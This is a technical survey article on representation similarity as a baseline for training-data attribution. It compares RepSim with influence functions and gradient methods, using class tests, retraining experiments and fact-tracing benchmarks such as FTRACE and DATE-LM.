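# Representation similarity (RepSim) as a baseline for training-data attribution

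## What does representation similarity measure, and how is it computed?

Representation similarity (RepSim) is a way of linking a trained model's behavior to particular examples in its training data. When a neural network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers, called a hidden representation of that input. RepSim ranks the training examples by how close their representations are to the test input's representation.

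Representation similarity (RepSim) comes from training-data attribution, which tries to score training examples by how much they contributed to a given output. In *Prototype Language Models*, Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) consider a language model that has produced a harmful response, copyrighted text or a false claim, and ask which training data made that output likely. RepSim needs only one pass of each example through the model, but an example can resemble a prediction without having caused it, so researchers mostly use RepSim as a baseline that more elaborate methods should beat.

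### The leave-one-out question

The most direct way to test a training example's causal effect is to remove it from the training set, retrain the model from scratch, and measure how much the loss on the test example (the error measure that training minimises) goes up. If it goes up a lot, the example was helping. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) call the effect of one training example on one test prediction "pointwise influence" in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*. Examples that improve the prediction are proponents, and examples that make it worse are opponents.

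Measuring the influence of each of n training examples by removing it and retraining means training n extra models, which is impractical for a large network. The result also depends on the architecture, the rest of the training set and the random seed. So most attribution methods estimate influence from a model that has already been trained, usually starting from gradients. The gradient of an example's loss has one number per model parameter, which is the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter changes.

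The best-known estimate is the influence function, which Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought to neural networks in 2017:

influence(train, test) ≈ ∇L(test)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(train)

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The training example's gradient represents its pull on the parameters. Multiplying by H⁻¹ converts that pull into a parameter movement, which is larger in directions where the loss curves less. Multiplying by the test gradient then converts the movement into a change in the test loss. *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) uses this sign, so a large positive score means that removing the example would raise the test loss. Other papers put a minus sign in front because they measure the effect of giving the example more weight rather than removing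 it.

The Hessian is the hardest part to compute because a model with p parameters has a Hessian with p² entries. *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP* (Pezeshkpour, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) estimates that storing it for BERT, a text model that is tiny by current standards, would take about 12 petabytes, so in practice everyone approximates it. A deeper problem is that the derivation of influence functions assumes a convex loss that training has driven to its minimum, and large language models satisfy neither condition. Ley and colleagues point out that the estimates can then differ from the results of actual leave-one-out retraining, and can change with the network's depth or the order of the data. So when RepSim agrees with an influence function, it agrees with an estimate that may be poor.

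Three simpler gradient methods are common in this literature. Grad-Dot drops the Hessian and takes the dot product of the two gradients. To a first approximation, this is how much the test loss would fall if the model took one small training step on the example. Grad-Cos, which some papers call Grad-Sim, divides the dot product by the lengths of both gradients, leaving only the angle between them. TracIn sums gradient products over checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, so it can capture an example's effect early in training as well as at the end.

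### Computing RepSim

RepSim does away with the gradients as well. Write h(·) for the hidden representation at some chosen layer:

RepSim(test, train) = cos(h(test), h(train)) = h(test)·h(train) / (|h(test)| |h(train)|)

RepSim runs every training example through the trained model once and stores one vector for each. It then runs the test example through the same model, computes the cosine between its vector and each stored vector, and sorts the training examples by the result. Each new test example requires one more forward pass and another search through the stored vectors. The formula doesn't include the loss or any information about what happened during training.

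Groups differ in which vector they store. For classifiers, it usually comes from the penultimate layer, the last one before the output. Hanawa and colleagues use that layer and also try concatenating all the hidden layers into one vector. Pezeshkpour and colleagues use the penultimate layer of BERT classifiers. Both groups compare cosine similarity, the dot product and Euclidean distance, which Pezeshkpour and colleagues label NN COS, NN DOT and NN EUC.

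A language model produces a vector for every token (a word or piece of a word), so RepSim needs a way to reduce many vectors to one. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, a benchmark of attribution methods for language models, keep only the last token's vector from the last layer. This is the usual choice because, in a model that reads left to right, only the final position's vector can depend on the whole text. Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, average the vectors over the steps at which the model decodes its answer and tune the choice of layer, a method they call EMBED. A variant called RDS+ averages the last layer's vectors over all tokens, with weights that depend on each token's position.

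What the score can detect also depends on whether the encoded text includes the answer. In the classifier version, the vector represents only the input, not the label. Encoding only the prompt in a language model likewise leaves out the answer. If two training examples share a prompt asking for the capital of Australia, but one answers Canberra and the other Sydney, their vectors would be identical and their cosine similarity exactly 1. If the encoded text runs to the end of the response, the two vectors can differ, by an amount that depends on the model. Jiao and colleagues encode whole examples, which in their toxicity task are prompts paired with responses.

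BM25, a standard search formula, is a useful comparison for RepSim. It ranks texts by the words they share with a query, giving rare words more weight, without using the model. Akyürek and colleagues apply it to the input and output together, so it can match words in the answer too. If BM25 finds the right training examples as well as RepSim does, then using the model's internal representation gave no advantage over matching words.

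A small example shows why most people use cosine similarity. Suppose each representation has only two numbers, and we compare two training examples, A and B, with a test input whose representation is (3, 4), which has length 5.

| Example | Representation | Length | Cosine with test | Dot product with test | Squared distance from test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 3) | 5 | 0.96 | 24 | 2 |
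| B | (20, 0) | 20 | 0.60 | 60 | 305 |

Cosine and distance both rank A first. The dot product ranks B first only because B's vector is long. If B were shortened to (5, 0), which points in the same direction, its dot product would drop to 15. Hanawa and colleagues show that a vector always beats a rival under the dot product if its length times its cosine with the test vector exceeds the rival's length. For B, that product is 20 × 0.60 = 12, which exceeds A's length of 5. The condition applies to any dot product, including Grad-Dot and the influence function, and in their image experiments those methods kept returning the same few examples with very large gradients.

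### What the score leaves out

The relation between RepSim and the gradient methods is exact for the last layer of a classifier and can be derived in a few lines.

The last layer multiplies h by a matrix W to get one score per class, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Write the correct answer as a one-hot vector, with a 1 for the right class and 0 everywhere else. The residual r is the vector of predicted probabilities minus that one-hot vector, so it records how wrong the model is and in which direction. For the row of W that belongs to class c, the gradient of the loss is the residual's c-th entry times the representation:

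∇L for row c = r_c · h

Now take the dot product of two examples' gradients. Each class contributes r_c r′_c (h·h′), and the second factor is the same for every class, so the sum is (r·r′)(h·h′). Dividing by the lengths gives

Grad-Cos = cos(r, r′) · cos(h, h′)

Hanawa and colleagues derive this formula for logistic regression, where the raw input takes the place of h. The last layer of a deep network has the same form, with h as its input. The gradients of the lower layers add terms that the formula does not cover, so for a whole network it is a guide but not exact. It still shows that RepSim is Grad-Cos without the first factor.

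Suppose there are two classes, cat and dog, and the model classifies the test image as a cat. If q is the probability the model gives to the wrong class, a training example labelled "cat" has residual (−q, q), and one labelled "dog" has (q, −q). The factor missing from RepSim, the cosine between the two residuals, is therefore 1 when the labels agree and −1 when they differ, however confident the model is. If A is a dog and B is a cat, Grad-Cos gives A a score of −0.96 and B a score of 0.60. RepSim still gives A 0.96 and ranks it as the best supporting evidence. But a training step on A would push the model towards classifying the test image as a dog, which makes A an opponent in Hammoudeh and Lowd's terms.

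In a well-trained classifier, near neighbours tend to share a label, because the last layer has to place the classes where a linear rule can separate them. The exceptions should be mostly borderline and mislabelled examples. Unfortunately, those are often what a person debugging a dataset is looking for.

The contrast is also weaker with more classes. The residual cosine can be negative only when two examples have different labels, and if the model spreads its probability evenly over ten classes, that negative value is only −1/9. Grad-Cos for A would then be about −0.11, which would move A from the top of the ranking to slightly worse than irrelevant, but would not give it a strongly negative score.

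Grad-Dot depends on the residual's length as well as its direction. Suppose A is a cat after all, and that the model gives the test image's predicted label a probability of 0.8. If the model gives A's label a probability of 0.5, Grad-Dot for the pair is 4.8. If the model has fitted A and gives its label 0.999, A's residual is nearly zero and Grad-Dot falls to about 0.01. RepSim is 0.96 in both cases, and so is Grad-Cos, because dividing by the gradients' lengths removes this information. Normalising protects both methods from examples with huge gradients, but it also means that neither score shows when an example has almost no gradient left.

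A fitted example should rank low if the model had already learned the answer before training on it. Akyürek and colleagues call this saturation. A language model may have learned a fact in its original training, in which case it learns nothing from a later fine-tuning example stating that fact, and a score near zero is correct. If the model instead learned the answer from the example, the tiny final gradient is misleading, and seeing the example's effect requires looking at earlier checkpoints, as TracIn does. RepSim gives both cases the same score because the finished model's representation of the example doesn't show when the model learned the answer.

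### What it costs

RepSim takes less computation than gradient similarity because it needs only a forward pass through the model. Jiao and colleagues estimate that a forward pass takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, while a full training step, which adds a backward pass, takes about six. When they selected fine-tuning data for an 8-billion-parameter model on a single GPU, RepSim took close to four hours and gradient similarity close to nine.

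Similarity's speed advantage is much larger over influence functions, which need another calculation with the Hessian for each new test example. On a BERT classifier, Pezeshkpour and colleagues found that an influence function over the top five layers took about five minutes per test example, while similarity took less than a ten-thousandth of a second. For their 1,821 test sentences, that is about six days compared with under 0.2 seconds. Restricting the influence function to the last linear layer cut its time to under a hundredth of a second per example, so most of the time goes to the layers below it.

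RepSim's clearest advantage is storage. A vector of 4,096 numbers, a typical size for an 8-billion-parameter model, takes about 8 kilobytes at 16 bits per number. The vectors for a million training examples take about 8 gigabytes, which an ordinary laptop can hold in memory. A gradient has one number for each model parameter, so for the same model it takes 16 gigabytes per example, or 16 petabytes for a million examples.

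In practice, gradient methods compress gradients before storing them. For some of their tasks, Jiao and colleagues use LESS, which projects each gradient down to 8,192 numbers before comparing them. That is only twice the size of the RepSim vector, so projection removes nearly all of the storage gap, though LESS still requires a backward pass.

At the scale of pretraining, even 8 kilobytes per passage is too much to store. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) index about 11 billion passages of training text for their model Steerling-8B in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. Full vectors of 4,096 numbers would take some 90 terabytes. The paper instead uses vectors of 1,024 numbers and compresses each one to 64 bytes, which produces an index of 808 gigabytes.

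### How researchers word the claim

Researchers who use RepSim are mostly careful not to overstate what it shows. Pezeshkpour and colleagues note that "there is no guarantee that similarity reflects 'influence' at all", but say they want to know whether it finds useful examples anyway. Jiao and colleagues list it with BM25 under "non-attribution baselines" because RepSim does not estimate how a training example affected the model.

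For any output, Steerling-8B retrieves the training passages whose representations are most similar to the output's. Madsen and colleagues introduce this feature with the words "Similarity not causation" and write that it measures "similarity in the model's own geometry". They add that the scores are meaningful provided they reflect the model's actual representation, which is automatic when the encoder used for retrieval also feeds the prediction.

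Their working system does not quite meet that condition, because its index holds embeddings from a different model. Before the search, a small trained network translates Steerling-8B's 4,096-number vectors into that model's 1,024-number space. The search therefore returns the nearest passages in the second model's space, and how well they reflect Steerling-8B's own space depends on the quality of the translation.

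## Did it beat influence functions on classifiers?

RepSim beat influence functions by a wide margin in the first broad comparison, which Hanawa and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2021. Most of that comparison, however, tested whether the chosen examples looked right. They ran 14 scoring methods on six datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10), questions (TREC), news items (AGNews) and two tables of measurements (Vehicle and Segment). The networks were small even for the time. All but one had fewer than 30,000 parameters. The exception had 2.2 million, and they left out the influence function there because it was too slow.

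For each test, they trained a model, drew 500 test examples, and scored every training example against each one. They repeated the whole procedure ten times.

### The three tests

The model randomization test detects methods that ignore the model. It compares a method's ranking under the trained network with its ranking under a network with random weights. A method fails if the two rankings agree, because they can't reflect anything the network learned. Comparing raw pixels always fails, because the pixels don't depend on the network.

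In the identical class test, a method passes on a test image if its top-ranked training example has the label the model predicted for that image. For example, the method fails if the model classifies a photograph as a cat and the top-ranked training example is labeled as a dog.

The identical subclass test is harder. Hanawa and colleagues randomly merged the original classes into two groups and trained the model to tell only the groups apart. If cats and frogs are in the same group, the top match for a cat must still be a cat, even though the training labels no longer distinguish the two.

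These are the average success rates. Relative influence is the cosine version of the influence function, so the length of the gradients doesn't affect it.

| Method | Identical class | Identical subclass |
|---|---|---|
| RepSim (last-layer cosine) | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Influence function | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Relative influence | 0.779 | 0.659 |
| Grad-Cos | 0.996 | 0.753 |
| Cosine of the raw inputs | 0.669 | 0.621 |

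RepSim easily beat the plain influence function, but Hanawa and colleagues recommended Grad-Cos, the only method they judged to do well on all three tests.

RepSim's average covers only the seven neural networks, because RepSim needs a hidden layer. The influence function's average covers six of those networks plus six logistic regressions. On the six networks they share, RepSim leads the influence function by even more, with 0.87 against 0.21 on class and 0.69 against 0.21 on subclass. Relative influence also loses its small lead on subclass, scoring 0.60 to RepSim's 0.69.

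The last row of the table shows that comparing raw inputs scores 0.64 on the subclass test across the seven networks, against 0.63 for RepSim, so running the inputs through the network gained nothing. A plausible explanation is that once cats and frogs share a label, separating them doesn't lower the loss, so the last layer can discard the difference. Taking the cosine over all the hidden layers together raised the subclass average to 0.738, but that version failed the randomization test, with a rank correlation of 0.78 on MNIST between the trained and the random network.

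Last-layer cosine passed the randomization test, while the last-layer dot product failed it, with a correlation of 0.85 on Vehicle. The standard for passing was lenient, since RepSim's correlation was 0.24 on MNIST and 0.60 on Segment, where the gradient methods stayed near zero. A random network probably keeps many similar inputs close together, so on an easy dataset much of RepSim's ranking may exist before any training.

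### Why the influence function did badly

The influence function is a dot product, so it tends to give long vectors higher scores. On CIFAR-10, it picked the same few training images, which had extremely large gradients, for test images of every class. In the news data, its top choice for a headline about John Kerry widening a poll lead in California was a sports story about the death of a Greek judo athlete. Grad-Cos chose a poll story about Bush and Kerry. RepSim chose a story about a hurricane approaching Florida, which the dataset files under science and technology, so it failed the class test here too.

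Relative influence, which divides out length, often fixed the problem. It raised the class score from 0.09 to 0.82 on the MNIST network and from 0.24 to 1.00 on the AGNews one. Length can't be the whole problem, though, because on the small CIFAR-10 network the score rose only from 0.10 to 0.12. Grad-Cos, which is the same calculation without the Hessian, scored 0.99 there, so the inverse Hessian or its approximation is probably the cause.

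Examples with very large gradients are often ones the model still gets badly wrong, because a large residual tends to produce a large gradient. They include outliers and mislabeled examples, which don't help explain why an image looks like a cat but are very useful for cleaning a dataset.

In *DualView*, Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues (2024) ran the class tests and also tested how well each method finds mislabeled training images. They changed the labels of some training images, added up each method's scores over all the test images, and measured how early the changed images appeared in the ranking. On MNIST, the influence function scored 0.107 on the identical class test, where guessing gets 0.1, and 0.991 on finding the changed labels, where guessing gets 0.5. A gradient similarity score close to Grad-Cos got 0.979 on identical class and 0.030 on finding the changed labels, so the better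 method on one test was the worse one on the other.

### What the class tests reward

Hanawa and colleagues used the randomization test as a minimum check of faithfulness, or whether an explanation reflects how the model works. They used the two class tests to check plausibility, or whether an explanation would convince a user. They argued that people who are shown a dog as the reason for a "cat" prediction will stop trusting the model even when it is right.

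Matching classes is a reasonable thing to want from an explanation, but none of these tests involved deleting an example and retraining the model. An example can therefore pass without having affected the prediction. RepSim's top match for a headline about Google's share offering was a story about hydrogen fuel research, which passed because both belong to science and technology. The class test would also mark a mislabelled photograph wrong even if it did a lot to push the model towards its answer, which would make it the right causal explanation.

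The class test also favours any score that uses the label. A method could get a perfect score just by discarding every training example whose label differs from the prediction. Grad-Cos uses the label through the cosine between residuals, which RepSim leaves out. When Hanawa and colleagues used the residual cosine alone on the subclass test, it did about as well as chance.

A method can do well on the class test without using the trained model. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) adapted the test to fine-tuned language models, with "safe" and "unsafe" as two of the labels. On that data, an off-the-shelf text encoder, GTE-Small, beat the gradient method LoGra.

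The influence function still did poorly when Yolcu and colleagues planted a cause for the model's predictions. They made the same alteration to some training images of one class and to test images of other classes, then kept the test images that the model now assigned to the altered class. The model had evidently learned the alteration, so the top-ranked training image should have been an altered one. On MNIST, the influence function never ranked an altered image first, while the gradient similarity score did so 97.7% of the time and guessing would do so 3% of the time. Their influence function covered only the last layer, and they did not test last-layer cosine.

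*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) raises a different objection to RepSim, which is that representation methods have no connection to what would have happened without a training example and no way to mark an example as harmful. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) partly answers the first complaint by showing that feature similarity exactly equals influence if training consists of a single step on a specially constructed extra loss. No classifier in these experiments was trained that way, so retraining is needed to test whether RepSim finds examples that mattered.

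### Deleting the examples and retraining

In 2021, Pezeshkpour and colleagues did retrain, using BERT on film-review sentiment (SST) and on MNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence implies a second. For each of 50 test examples, they deleted the training examples that a method ranked highest, retrained the model, and recorded the change in the probability of the originally predicted class. A larger drop meant that the prediction had depended more on the deleted examples.

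| Ranking method | SST, 500 deleted | MNLI, 50 deleted | MNLI, 500 deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.021 | −0.039 | −0.029 |
| RepSim (cosine) | −0.430 | −0.088 | −0.306 |
| Euclidean distance | −0.540 | −0.102 | −0.266 |
| Influence function | −0.526 | −0.042 | −0.407 |

RepSim clearly found examples that mattered, at least as a group. Deleting its top 500 training examples on SST lowered the probability by 0.43, while deleting 500 at random did almost nothing. Whether it beat the influence function depends on the dataset and the number of deletions. On SST, Euclidean distance was about level with the influence function and cosine was a little behind. On MNLI, the influence function beat RepSim with 500 deletions. With 50 deletions, all three similarity measures beat all five gradient methods, but the drops were small and there were only 50 test examples.

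Five hundred examples are also 5% of the MNLI training set. A ranking can do well on this test even if many of its examples had no effect or the opposite effect.

The timing comparison and the removal test used different versions of the influence function. The version that took five minutes per test example covered BERT's top five layers, while the removal test used the much faster last-layer version. Pezeshkpour and colleagues found that the two versions rank examples much alike, so the slower one might not have done better in the removal test. But the last-layer version starts from the same representation as RepSim and adds the residuals and a small Hessian. The table therefore mostly shows how much those additions help, which is somewhat on MNLI with 500 deletions and very little on SST.

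Pezeshkpour and colleagues then looked for the source of a known error in the training data. Models trained on MNLI tend to predict that one sentence implies another if the two share most of their words. For example, such a model may wrongly predict that "The banker was sued by the lawyer" implies "The banker sued the lawyer". The HANS dataset is designed to elicit this error. For the cases where BERT made it, the researchers measured the word overlap between the two sentences of the top-ranked training example. The overlap should be high if the method had found the source of the error.

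RepSim scored 0.56, Grad-Cos and relative influence both scored 0.55, and the plain influence function scored 0.43, against 0.40 for random examples. So RepSim did as well as the best gradient methods here. Cosine similarity in an untuned sentence encoder scored only 0.38, which suggests that RepSim's result depended on the fine-tuned model's own representation. But the measure ignores labels, so a training pair with high overlap that was correctly marked "not implied" would raise a method's score, even though it should have taught the model not to treat overlap as a sign of implication.

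For images, *A Simple and Efficient Baseline for Data Attribution on Images* (Singla, Sandoval-Segura et al., 2023) measured similarity in a separate network, trained on CIFAR-10 images without labels, rather than in the classifier itself. It used this similarity to rank training images, then searched for the smallest set whose removal would make a retrained classifier get a given test image wrong. With at most 1,280 removals, this worked for 55% of test images. TRAK, a gradient method, reached 28% using 20 trained models, and Datamodels, which fits a predictor to the results of many retrainings, reached 31% using 10,000. With 50,000 models, Datamodels did better than the similarity baseline, which found the smaller set for only 16% of test images and tied on 44%.

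That is strong causal evidence for similarity, but not quite for RepSim. Features from an ordinary supervised network, which are closer to what RepSim uses, did worse than features learned without labels. Singla and colleagues also ranked only training images from the test image's own class, a choice they found "critical". This restriction manually adds the label information that RepSim lacks.

### Do they pick the same examples?

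Two methods can perform similarly in a removal test even if they select different examples to remove. On BERT, Pezeshkpour and colleagues found only a modest rank correlation between similarity and gradient methods. But the influence function and Grad-Dot gave similar rankings, as did relative influence and Grad-Cos, so leaving out the Hessian changed the rankings little.

Schoenegger and Roth's *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (November 2026) found considerably lower rank correlations between methods in language models than those reported for BERT, and negligible ones between gradient and embedding methods. They compared 12 methods on seven base models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, fine-tuning each model on five datasets and scoring 1,000 random training documents per model.

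Schoenegger and Roth also ran an easier test, which measured how often one method's scores predict which of two training documents another method ranks higher. Chance is 0.5. Pairs of methods of the same kind often scored above 0.75, but no pairing of RepSim with a gradient method scored above 0.65. The researchers suggest that this kind of agreement may explain why different kinds of method often perform similarly in practice. For RepSim and gradient methods, agreement of at most 0.65 seems too low to explain much of that similarity. Repetition in training sets may matter more, because it lets two methods find different examples that taught the model the same thing.

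Schoenegger and Roth did no retraining, so we can't tell from their results which method is right when two disagree. They also scored RepSim with a dot product, while most studies use cosine similarity, and some of the disagreement may come from differences in vector length.

For Olmo 3, one of the base models, they compared top-five lists by hand, including those for the test example in each dataset on which two methods agreed most. Even on the mathematics example where RepSim and raw gradients agreed most, they shared only two of their five documents. Those two differed from the others in having no instruction to think step by step. On the fact-tracing data, RepSim and raw gradients shared three documents, and RepSim and BM25, which only matches words, shared all five.

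## Can it trace a language model's fact to the text that taught it?

RepSim can often find a training text that states a fact the language model has given, but on most benchmarks a plain word search finds these texts more reliably. It is less clear that RepSim finds the text the model learned the fact from. In the few experiments that checked this by retraining the model, the best gradient methods usually did better than RepSim.

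Akyürek and colleagues called this task fact tracing and built the first benchmark for it, FTRACE. The main difficulty is getting an answer key, because nobody knows which sentences in a huge pretraining corpus taught a model that Kenneth Leighton played the piano. So they fine-tuned a pretrained model on sentences that state particular facts, and kept only the facts the model got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards. They could then assume the model had learned those facts from the sentences they supplied.

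### The first benchmark

The model was MT5-base, which has 580 million parameters and fills gaps in sentences. The main dataset, FTRACE-TREx, took its training sentences from Wikipedia abstracts and labeled each with the facts it expresses. The researchers blanked out the subject or object of each fact and trained MT5 to restore it. The test questions covered the same facts in template form, such as "Kenneth Leighton plays ___". A training sentence counted as correct if it expressed the same fact as the question.

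A full influence function would have taken too much computation, so the researchers used TracIn to represent the gradient methods and worked hard to optimize it. They used three checkpoints, divided each gradient by its length, rescaled the gradients as the optimizer had done during training, and picked the layers that worked best. Scoring a few hundred candidates for one question still took about 15 minutes, which ruled out ranking all 1.56 million training examples.

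Each method therefore reranked a small candidate set: every correct sentence, BM25's top 100, 100 random examples with the same answer as the question, and 100 other random examples. This helps RepSim and TracIn, which have far fewer wrong sentences to rank than in a full search, but not BM25, whose top 100 sentences are all in the set.

The results below are mean reciprocal ranks (MRR). A question scores 1 if the highest-ranked correct sentence is first in the ranking, 1/2 if it is second, 1/3 if it is third, and so on. MRR is the average score over all questions, multiplied here by 100.

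| Method | Fine-tuned model | Pretrained model |
|---|---|---|
| RepSim | 64.29 | 60.59 |
| TracIn | 48.56 | 62.38 |
| BM25 (uses no model) | 77.55 | 77.55 |

BM25 won easily. RepSim was well ahead of TracIn on the fine-tuned model and slightly behind it on the pretrained one.

The pretrained column counts against RepSim as a causal method. The pretrained model got these facts wrong and had not yet trained on the FTRACE examples, but RepSim still scored 60.59 using its representations. The fine-tuning that taught the model the facts raised the score by less than four points. Most of what RepSim picked up was there before the fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning can't have caused it.

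RepSim was probably picking up shared words. Of the layers the researchers tried, it worked best with the embedding layer, which looks up a vector for each token before the network combines any of them. Averaging those vectors gives the same result for any two sentences that contain the same tokens, whatever their order. At this layer, RepSim works like BM25, except that it can match related words as well as identical ones and doesn't give rare words extra weight.

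For the question about the composer Kenneth Leighton, RepSim's top two sentences were about Clara Leighton, an artist, and Lillian Leighton, a silent film actress. Its third was about the composer. BM25's top three were all correct, and TracIn's were all wrong.

RepSim can do much worse when the pool is larger. *FASTTRACK* (Chen, Kang and colleagues, 2024) used a single pool of 10,000 FTRACE-TREx examples for 100 questions and measured F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. RepSim scored 0.01, TracIn 0.02 and BM25 0.40. For a question about where "Comptroller of Maryland" is a legal term, RepSim returned sentences about the mayor of Moscow, an embassy in Nicosia and the town council of Edmonton. All are about government, but none supports the answer. The larger pool is probably only part of the reason for the low score, since *FASTTRACK* also didn't limit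 its questions to facts the model had learned in fine-tuning.

### Saturation

Akyürek and colleagues attribute part of TracIn's poor result to saturation, the loss of signal when a model has already learned an answer. MT5's pretraining data included Wikipedia, and before fine-tuning, the right answer was already among its top three predictions for 24.3% of the questions. For the other questions, the right answer may have ranked just below the top three, so the model may have had little left to learn from fine-tuning.

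Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, give a formula for how confidence shrinks a language model's gradients. If p is the probability the model gives to the correct token, the usual loss is −log p. They compare it with the negative log-odds, −log(p/(1−p)). Differentiating both gives

∇(−log p) = (1 − p) · ∇(−log(p/(1−p)))

The two gradients point the same way, but the usual one has an extra factor of 1 − p, which is close to zero when the model is confident.

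Dividing a text's gradient by its length doesn't solve the problem, because the gradient is a sum over all the tokens. Tokens the model still predicts poorly dominate the sum, and the token that states a well-learned fact contributes almost nothing.

Saturation doesn't fully explain the FTRACE results. It should hurt TracIn most on facts that MT5 learned in pretraining, because the fine-tuning checkpoints come after the model has learned them. But with the fine-tuned model, TracIn scored 64.18 on those facts and 48.56 on facts learned in fine-tuning, while RepSim fell to 51.21 on the pretraining facts. Akyürek and colleagues warn against comparing the two sets directly, because facts learned in pretraining have about 2.5 times as many correct sentences. But the extra sentences should have made the task easier for RepSim too. RepSim's lead over TracIn therefore seems to depend on which facts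 researchers test.

The researchers built a second dataset, FTRACE-Synth, from invented facts, to remove saturation and most of the word overlap. Its 5,000 entities are numbers with four spellings each, such as "4-entity" and "entity-IV", and each relation has two wordings. The pretrained model got every question wrong, and the fine-tuned one got 81% right. TracIn scored an MRR of 100, RepSim 99.58 and BM25 87.69.

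So RepSim can beat word search when the question and the training text share fewer words. But the test was too easy to show a difference between RepSim and TracIn. Each question had about 62 correct examples among a few hundred candidates, and MRR counts only the highest-ranked one.

### Swapping the answers

In DATE-LM, Jiao and colleagues reran FTRACE on newer models that generate text from left to right. They used 285 facts and 6,708 training examples, few enough to rank every example. They suspected that methods can score well on FTRACE by matching words, so they also built a test in which word matching helps much less.

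Twenty answers, such as "Italy", were each replaced with a false answer in half of the training examples where they appeared. One altered example gave Canada as the country where the cheese caciocavallo was created. After fine-tuning, the model made the same swap on some new questions, for example answering "Canada" when asked where Pietro Ferrero died. The task is to find the altered examples behind an answer like this. A question about Ferrero's death and a sentence about cheese share almost no words, which leaves BM25 little basis for matching them.

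As a group, the altered examples caused the false answers. Llama-3.1-8B gave the swapped answer to 43.6% of the held-out questions after training with the altered examples, and to 1.9% without them.

The table shows Recall@50, the share of the correct training examples that a method places in its top 50.

| Test | Model | BM25 | RepSim | Grad-Cos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTRACE | Pythia-1B | 0.780 | 0.120 | 0.226 |
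| FTRACE | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.858 | 0.450 | 0.129 |
| FTRACE | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.866 | 0.370 | 0.257 |
| Swapped answers | Pythia-1B | 0.305 | 0.376 | 0.493 |
| Swapped answers | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.236 | 0.552 | 0.584 |
| Swapped answers | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.313 | 0.625 | 0.626 |

On FTRACE, BM25 scored far higher than RepSim and Grad-Cos on every model. RepSim beat Grad-Cos on both Llama models but not on Pythia. With swapped answers, BM25 came last, and Grad-Cos led RepSim, though its lead shrank to zero on the largest model.

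On this second test, Grad-Dot reached only 0.226 on Llama-3.1-8B, well below RepSim and even below BM25. Jiao and colleagues' conclusion that attribution methods consistently beat the simpler baselines is therefore too strong.

The second test also lacks an obvious baseline, one that retrieves examples by their answer alone. Akyürek and colleagues included one because they had noticed that gradient and representation methods tend to retrieve examples with the same answer as the question. In the swapped-answer test, all the altered examples behind a false "Canada" have the answer "Canada", so a method could score well just by matching answers. Without the baseline, we can't tell how well.

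Yu and colleagues point out that fact-tracing benchmarks differ in several ways at once, so it is hard to tell why BM25 wins on some and loses on others. Their benchmark, CATT, changes one thing at a time. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on made-up facts, such as a new function that always returns the same value, then asked the model about them in a format that none of the relevant documents used. They varied the number of documents per fact from 1 to 50, and in some versions added decoys that copied the question's format but described a different function.

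RepSim did badly in every version, and so did most gradient methods. On the function task, TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 with one document per fact to below 0.1 with fifty. EK-FAC, an influence function with an approximate Hessian, fell from 0.70 to 0.45. BM25 did well because each function has a unique name that appears in both the question and the right documents.

Yu and colleagues take RepSim's failure as evidence that final representations lack useful attribution signals, but they tested only the last token's vector from the last layer, which has to represent a whole document. Akyürek and colleagues got their best results by averaging over tokens at the start of the network.

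The gradient methods were easier to fix. With fifty documents per fact and decoys, Grad-Dot's recall rose from 0.01 to 1.00 when the researchers switched the loss to the negative log-odds and averaged only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. RepSim may therefore have beaten gradient methods in some earlier comparisons because those comparisons used the default loss.

### Deleting what the method found

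An answer key shows which texts state a fact or contain a planted error, but not how much each one affected the model. To measure that, Jiao and colleagues returned to the swapped answers. They deleted each method's ten highest-ranked examples per entity, retrained the model, and repeated the questions that had always produced the false answer before retraining. The table shows how often the false answer persisted, so lower is better.

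| Method | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepSim | 0.133 | 0.283 | 0.202 |
| Grad-Cos | 0.127 | 0.102 | 0.010 |
| LESS | 0.124 | 0.148 | 0.230 |
| Grad-Dot | 0.170 | 0.241 | 0.325 |
| BM25 | 0.179 | 0.222 | 0.273 |

On Llama-3.1-8B, RepSim and Grad-Cos performed almost equally at retrieval, with a recall of 0.625 against 0.626 and an MRR (on a scale of 0 to 1) of 0.965 against 0.970. But the false answer persisted 20.2% of the time after RepSim's choices were deleted, and only 1.0% of the time after Grad-Cos's were. Recall measures how many correct examples a list contains, treating them all as equally important. If a few altered examples were mainly responsible for the false answer, deleting two lists with the same recall could have very different effects.

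RepSim's other results are mixed. It beat LESS and Grad-Dot on the 8B model, but on Llama-3.2-1B it did worse than every other method, including BM25. On Pythia-1B it scored nearly the same as Grad-Cos, but Pythia had learned the swap on only 9.1% of the held-out questions. That is about 25 questions, too few to distinguish 0.133 from 0.127.

The experiment should also have included a control that deleted ten examples at random. From the size of the dataset, each swap should have about 60 altered examples on average, so even a perfect method that deletes ten would leave about 50 from which the model could still learn the same false answer. It is surprising that deleting ten cut the false answers from 100% to 20%, let alone to 1%. Some answers probably changed only because retraining never produces quite the same model. Each figure is an average over five rounds of answering, apparently from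 a single retrained model, so the small gaps in the table mean little, though the gap between RepSim and Grad-Cos on the 8B model is harder to dismiss.

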